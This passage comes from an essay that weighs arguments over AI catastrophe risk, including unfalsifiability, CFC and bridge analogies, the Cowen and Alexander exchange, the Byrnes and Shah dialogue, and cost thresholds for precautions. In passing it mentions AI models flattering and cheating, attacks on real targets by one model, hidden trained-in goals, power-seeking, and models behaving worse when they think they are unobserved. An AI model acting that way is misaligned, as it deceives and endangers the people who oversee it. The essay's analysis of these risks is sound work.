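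The cookie example works because we already know a lot about co-workers, including that they rarely poison people. We know much less about AI systems. The comparison would also be closer if the company had interviewed thousands of applicants and hired only those who brought cookies. The cookies would then be weaker evidence of generosity, but they still would not be evidence of poison.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies to the essay almost line by line. S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people or take over, so even a model that wanted to destroy humanity would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also disputes the claim that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite is human and not alien, giving the example of several models' odd fascination with spirals, which people struggle to explain.

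The argument from unknown failure modes doesn't depend on who is right about this, because the goals only have to differ from the intended ones. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous. Another replied that this argument differs from the book's and needs separate support. The reply is fair, but it also means that refuting the book wouldn't refute every argument for concern.

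Other commenters objected to the demand for empirical evidence. They argued that if a future system's abilities would logically create a risk, the fact that nobody has observed the risk yet doesn't rule it out. This is a reasonable defence of the first two conclusions, but it doesn't justify 99%, because the reasoning itself may be flawed.

If a theory of doom predicts little about the present, good news about the present should lower confidence in it only slightly. Suppose someone is 50% confident in such a theory. If the theory is true, there is a 5% chance that people will catch current models plotting against them, and if the optimistic alternative is true, the chance is 1%. If nobody catches any, confidence in the theory should fall only to 49%. Had the chance under the theory been 50%, confidence would fall to 34%.

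The same rule applies to the theory's supporters. If they count misbehaviour by current models as evidence for the theory, they must count good behaviour as evidence against it, though not necessarily as equally strong evidence.

Even a successful prediction may not be evidence for one theory over another. MIRI's supporters sometimes give it credit for predicting that AI would exploit flaws in its objectives. One commenter on the forum noted that researchers had already seen this in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone familiar with that field could have predicted similar failures without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

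The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a serious objection to near-certainty but a much weaker one to the other conclusions. The claim that nobody can show that this system is safe is easy to test, because showing that the system is safe would refute it. There is also more evidence now than when Barnett and colleagues wrote. They expect the most plausible risks to have direct precedents in existing systems, and Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real targets in July 2026 are a more worrying precedent than the flattery and cheating they mentioned.

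### Whether the argument condemns every new technology

The argument that unknown failure modes are enough to justify alarm proves too much, meaning that it leads to false conclusions when people apply it to other cases. Cars, planes and electricity all had failure modes that their inventors didn't foresee. By the same argument, people should have rejected these technologies, and nearly everyone is glad that they didn't.

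The objection refutes the simple argument that designers will overlook something and disaster will therefore follow, but not a version that includes the one-try condition, because no car crash could have prevented people from building a safer car. Cars still kill more than a million people a year. People have accepted those deaths in exchange for the benefits, but they could make that trade only because each crash harmed a small number of people.

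A better comparison would use technologies whose unknown failures could have caused irreversible harm around the world. There are few of these, and some turned out well partly by luck. In the 1930s manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because they seemed safer than the toxic gases they replaced. Chemists did not realize until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for research on ozone, pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists were ready to understand it.

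The CFC case supports both sides. People found an unforeseen failure, agreed on a treaty in 1987 and largely fixed the problem. But they had time to do so because of an earlier choice made for reasons other than safety.

A related objection is that warnings about AI itself have repeatedly proved wrong. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed a version in which safety advocates worry about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and each time the models turn out to be safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how strong the warnings were. If each of ten steps carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all ten safely would be about 60%, so we should expect a run of false alarms. If each carried a 50% risk, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. A good record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that each step would probably be fatal, but only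 weak evidence against the claim that it might be.

The risk may also grow with each step. If someone drives heavier and heavier lorries over a bridge, each safe crossing shows that the bridge can carry that weight, but doesn't show that it can carry the next, heavier lorry.

### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as important as AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he observes that nobody really knew what changes the printing press would bring when it was new. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific scenario, including extinction, unlikely. He also thinks people who debate AI risk at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe but it is hard to imagine how a whole future would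 fit together.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied that it is a fallacy to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. Listing a hundred possible outcomes, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, wouldn't show that the risk is 1%. As with counts of possible goals, the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

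He doesn't think history offers an obvious starting point for estimating the risk either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one and replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument.

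Alexander's main point is right, but he is a little unfair to Cowen, who never promises that everything will be fine. Cowen expects great upheaval, supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He argues for going ahead partly because he sees no safe alternative, since the unusually stable period Americans have lived through is ending anyway. This matters because a decision about AI should compare its risks with those of a world without it, rather than with perfect safety.

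Deep uncertainty is an equally bad reason to be confident of doom. If nobody can predict the effects of AI, a 99% estimate of doom is no more justified than a 1% estimate. Yudkowsky could answer that he isn't uncertain in this sense, since he claims to know the outcome without knowing the path, as the novice does in chess. That position is consistent, but his confidence then has to come from evidence about what AI will aim for, not from the difficulty of predicting the future.

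Cowen's remark about imagination also applies to Yudkowsky, who saw no route to success. If success is generally harder to imagine than failure, being unable to imagine success is weaker evidence of failure than it seems.

Alexander adds that someone with no information at all about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This rule can't apply to every statement about the future of AI. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because only one of them can be true. Alexander himself estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he attributes that estimate to having thought about the question a lot, not to ignorance.

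### Not knowing how to succeed and being almost sure to fail

Steven Byrnes distinguished two claims in an online discussion of a published dialogue between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah. The weaker claim is that nobody knows how to make sure an AI ends up with a particular goal that people want. The stronger claim is that a training process with some randomness in it would be, say, 99% likely to produce a goal incompatible with human life. Byrnes tentatively thought that Yudkowsky had not justified the stronger claim in the dialogue, although he considered 99% a reasonable guess for at least some training methods.

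Shah said he had spent most of the dialogue looking for the argument that convinced Yudkowsky that doom was nearly certain, not just plausible, and hadn't found it. He had described a scenario in which developers simply scale up AI and train it through debate, in which AI systems argue with one another and a judge picks the winner. The developers add no extra safeguards, such as tools for examining a system's reasoning, and people survive because the systems happen not to try to win at any cost. Shah wasn't recommending this, and called it a story in which humanity "covers itself in shame" by taking a huge risk.

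Byrnes put the chance that an AI trained through debate would have destructive motives above 50%. He argued that debate training would give the AI no direct reason to like or dislike taking over the world, just as people have no feelings about the spacing of pebbles on a pavement unless it affects something else they want. But the training would make the AI value something about winning debates, and power would probably help it get more of that.

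Shah replied that a 50% chance of doom in his scenario seemed plausible. He thought his own figure might be 30%, but called it very unstable. He also agreed that nobody had a plan that deserved confidence. The two sides disagreed much less than their reputations would suggest. Shah accepted the first conclusion outright and rejected only the third, and a 30% chance of catastrophe is more than enough to support the second.

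### Observations that would change the estimate

What happens after an AI failure is repaired is more informative than the failure itself, because people who expect gradual correction also predict many visible failures. The argument from unknown failure modes gains support if repairs that worked on one generation of models repeatedly stop working on the next, or if serious failures keep being of kinds nobody had listed. It loses support if the same methods keep working through several large increases in ability and the share of failures that are new in kind steadily falls.

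Developers and their critics could also write down, before each major release, how they expect the new model to misbehave. If the developers were usually right, that would be evidence that they understand their systems. It would also count against the argument if researchers who didn't know what to look for could reliably find hidden goals that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret because a model may recognize that it is being tested. The evidence would be more convincing if models behaved equally well whether or not they believed they were being observed. If they behaved worse whenever they believed a test was over, that would be one of the clearest signs that the reassuring evidence so far is unreliable.

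### Acting on a wide range of estimates

Decision-makers don't have to settle on one probability. A precaution is worth its cost if

p > c / (rL)

where p is the chance of catastrophe, c is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. The table uses invented costs on a scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
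| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests before release | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| The means to halt AI projects quickly | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| A long worldwide pause | 200 | 50% | 40% |

On these numbers, Pope, at about 5%, and Alexander, at 33%, should both support the first two precautions. MIRI, at above 90%, should also support the pause. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues puts the chance that a single being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%. Someone who thought catastrophe was that unlikely would reject all three precautions.

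People can also agree about the risk but disagree about a pause. If the loss includes all future generations and is a thousand times larger, the pause is worthwhile at a risk of only 0.04%. If a pause would delay cures for major diseases by decades, its harm could be much greater than 200.

A decision-maker who can't tell which expert is right can average their estimates, giving more weight to those with better reasons. Even a 10% weight on MIRI's figure makes the overall risk at least 9%. This is a strong reason not to ignore an alarming minority view, but the weight has to depend on the reasons behind the view, because otherwise anyone could change policy by announcing an extreme number.

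Being able to pause later can be worth a lot even when pausing now isn't. Suppose the risk is 30%, but within a few years evidence will show that it is either 88% (with a one-in-three chance) or 1%. On the table's numbers, pausing now would lose 50 units. Waiting, and pausing only if the risk proves to be 88%, would gain 80 units on average, so the ability to pause later would be worth up to that much. MIRI recommends building such an "off switch" and hopes it will attract people who oppose a full ban, since it could also help with smaller accidents.

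This calculation assumes the evidence will arrive before the catastrophe. MIRI thinks we probably wouldn't survive waiting to see, because AI is advancing fast and nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is.
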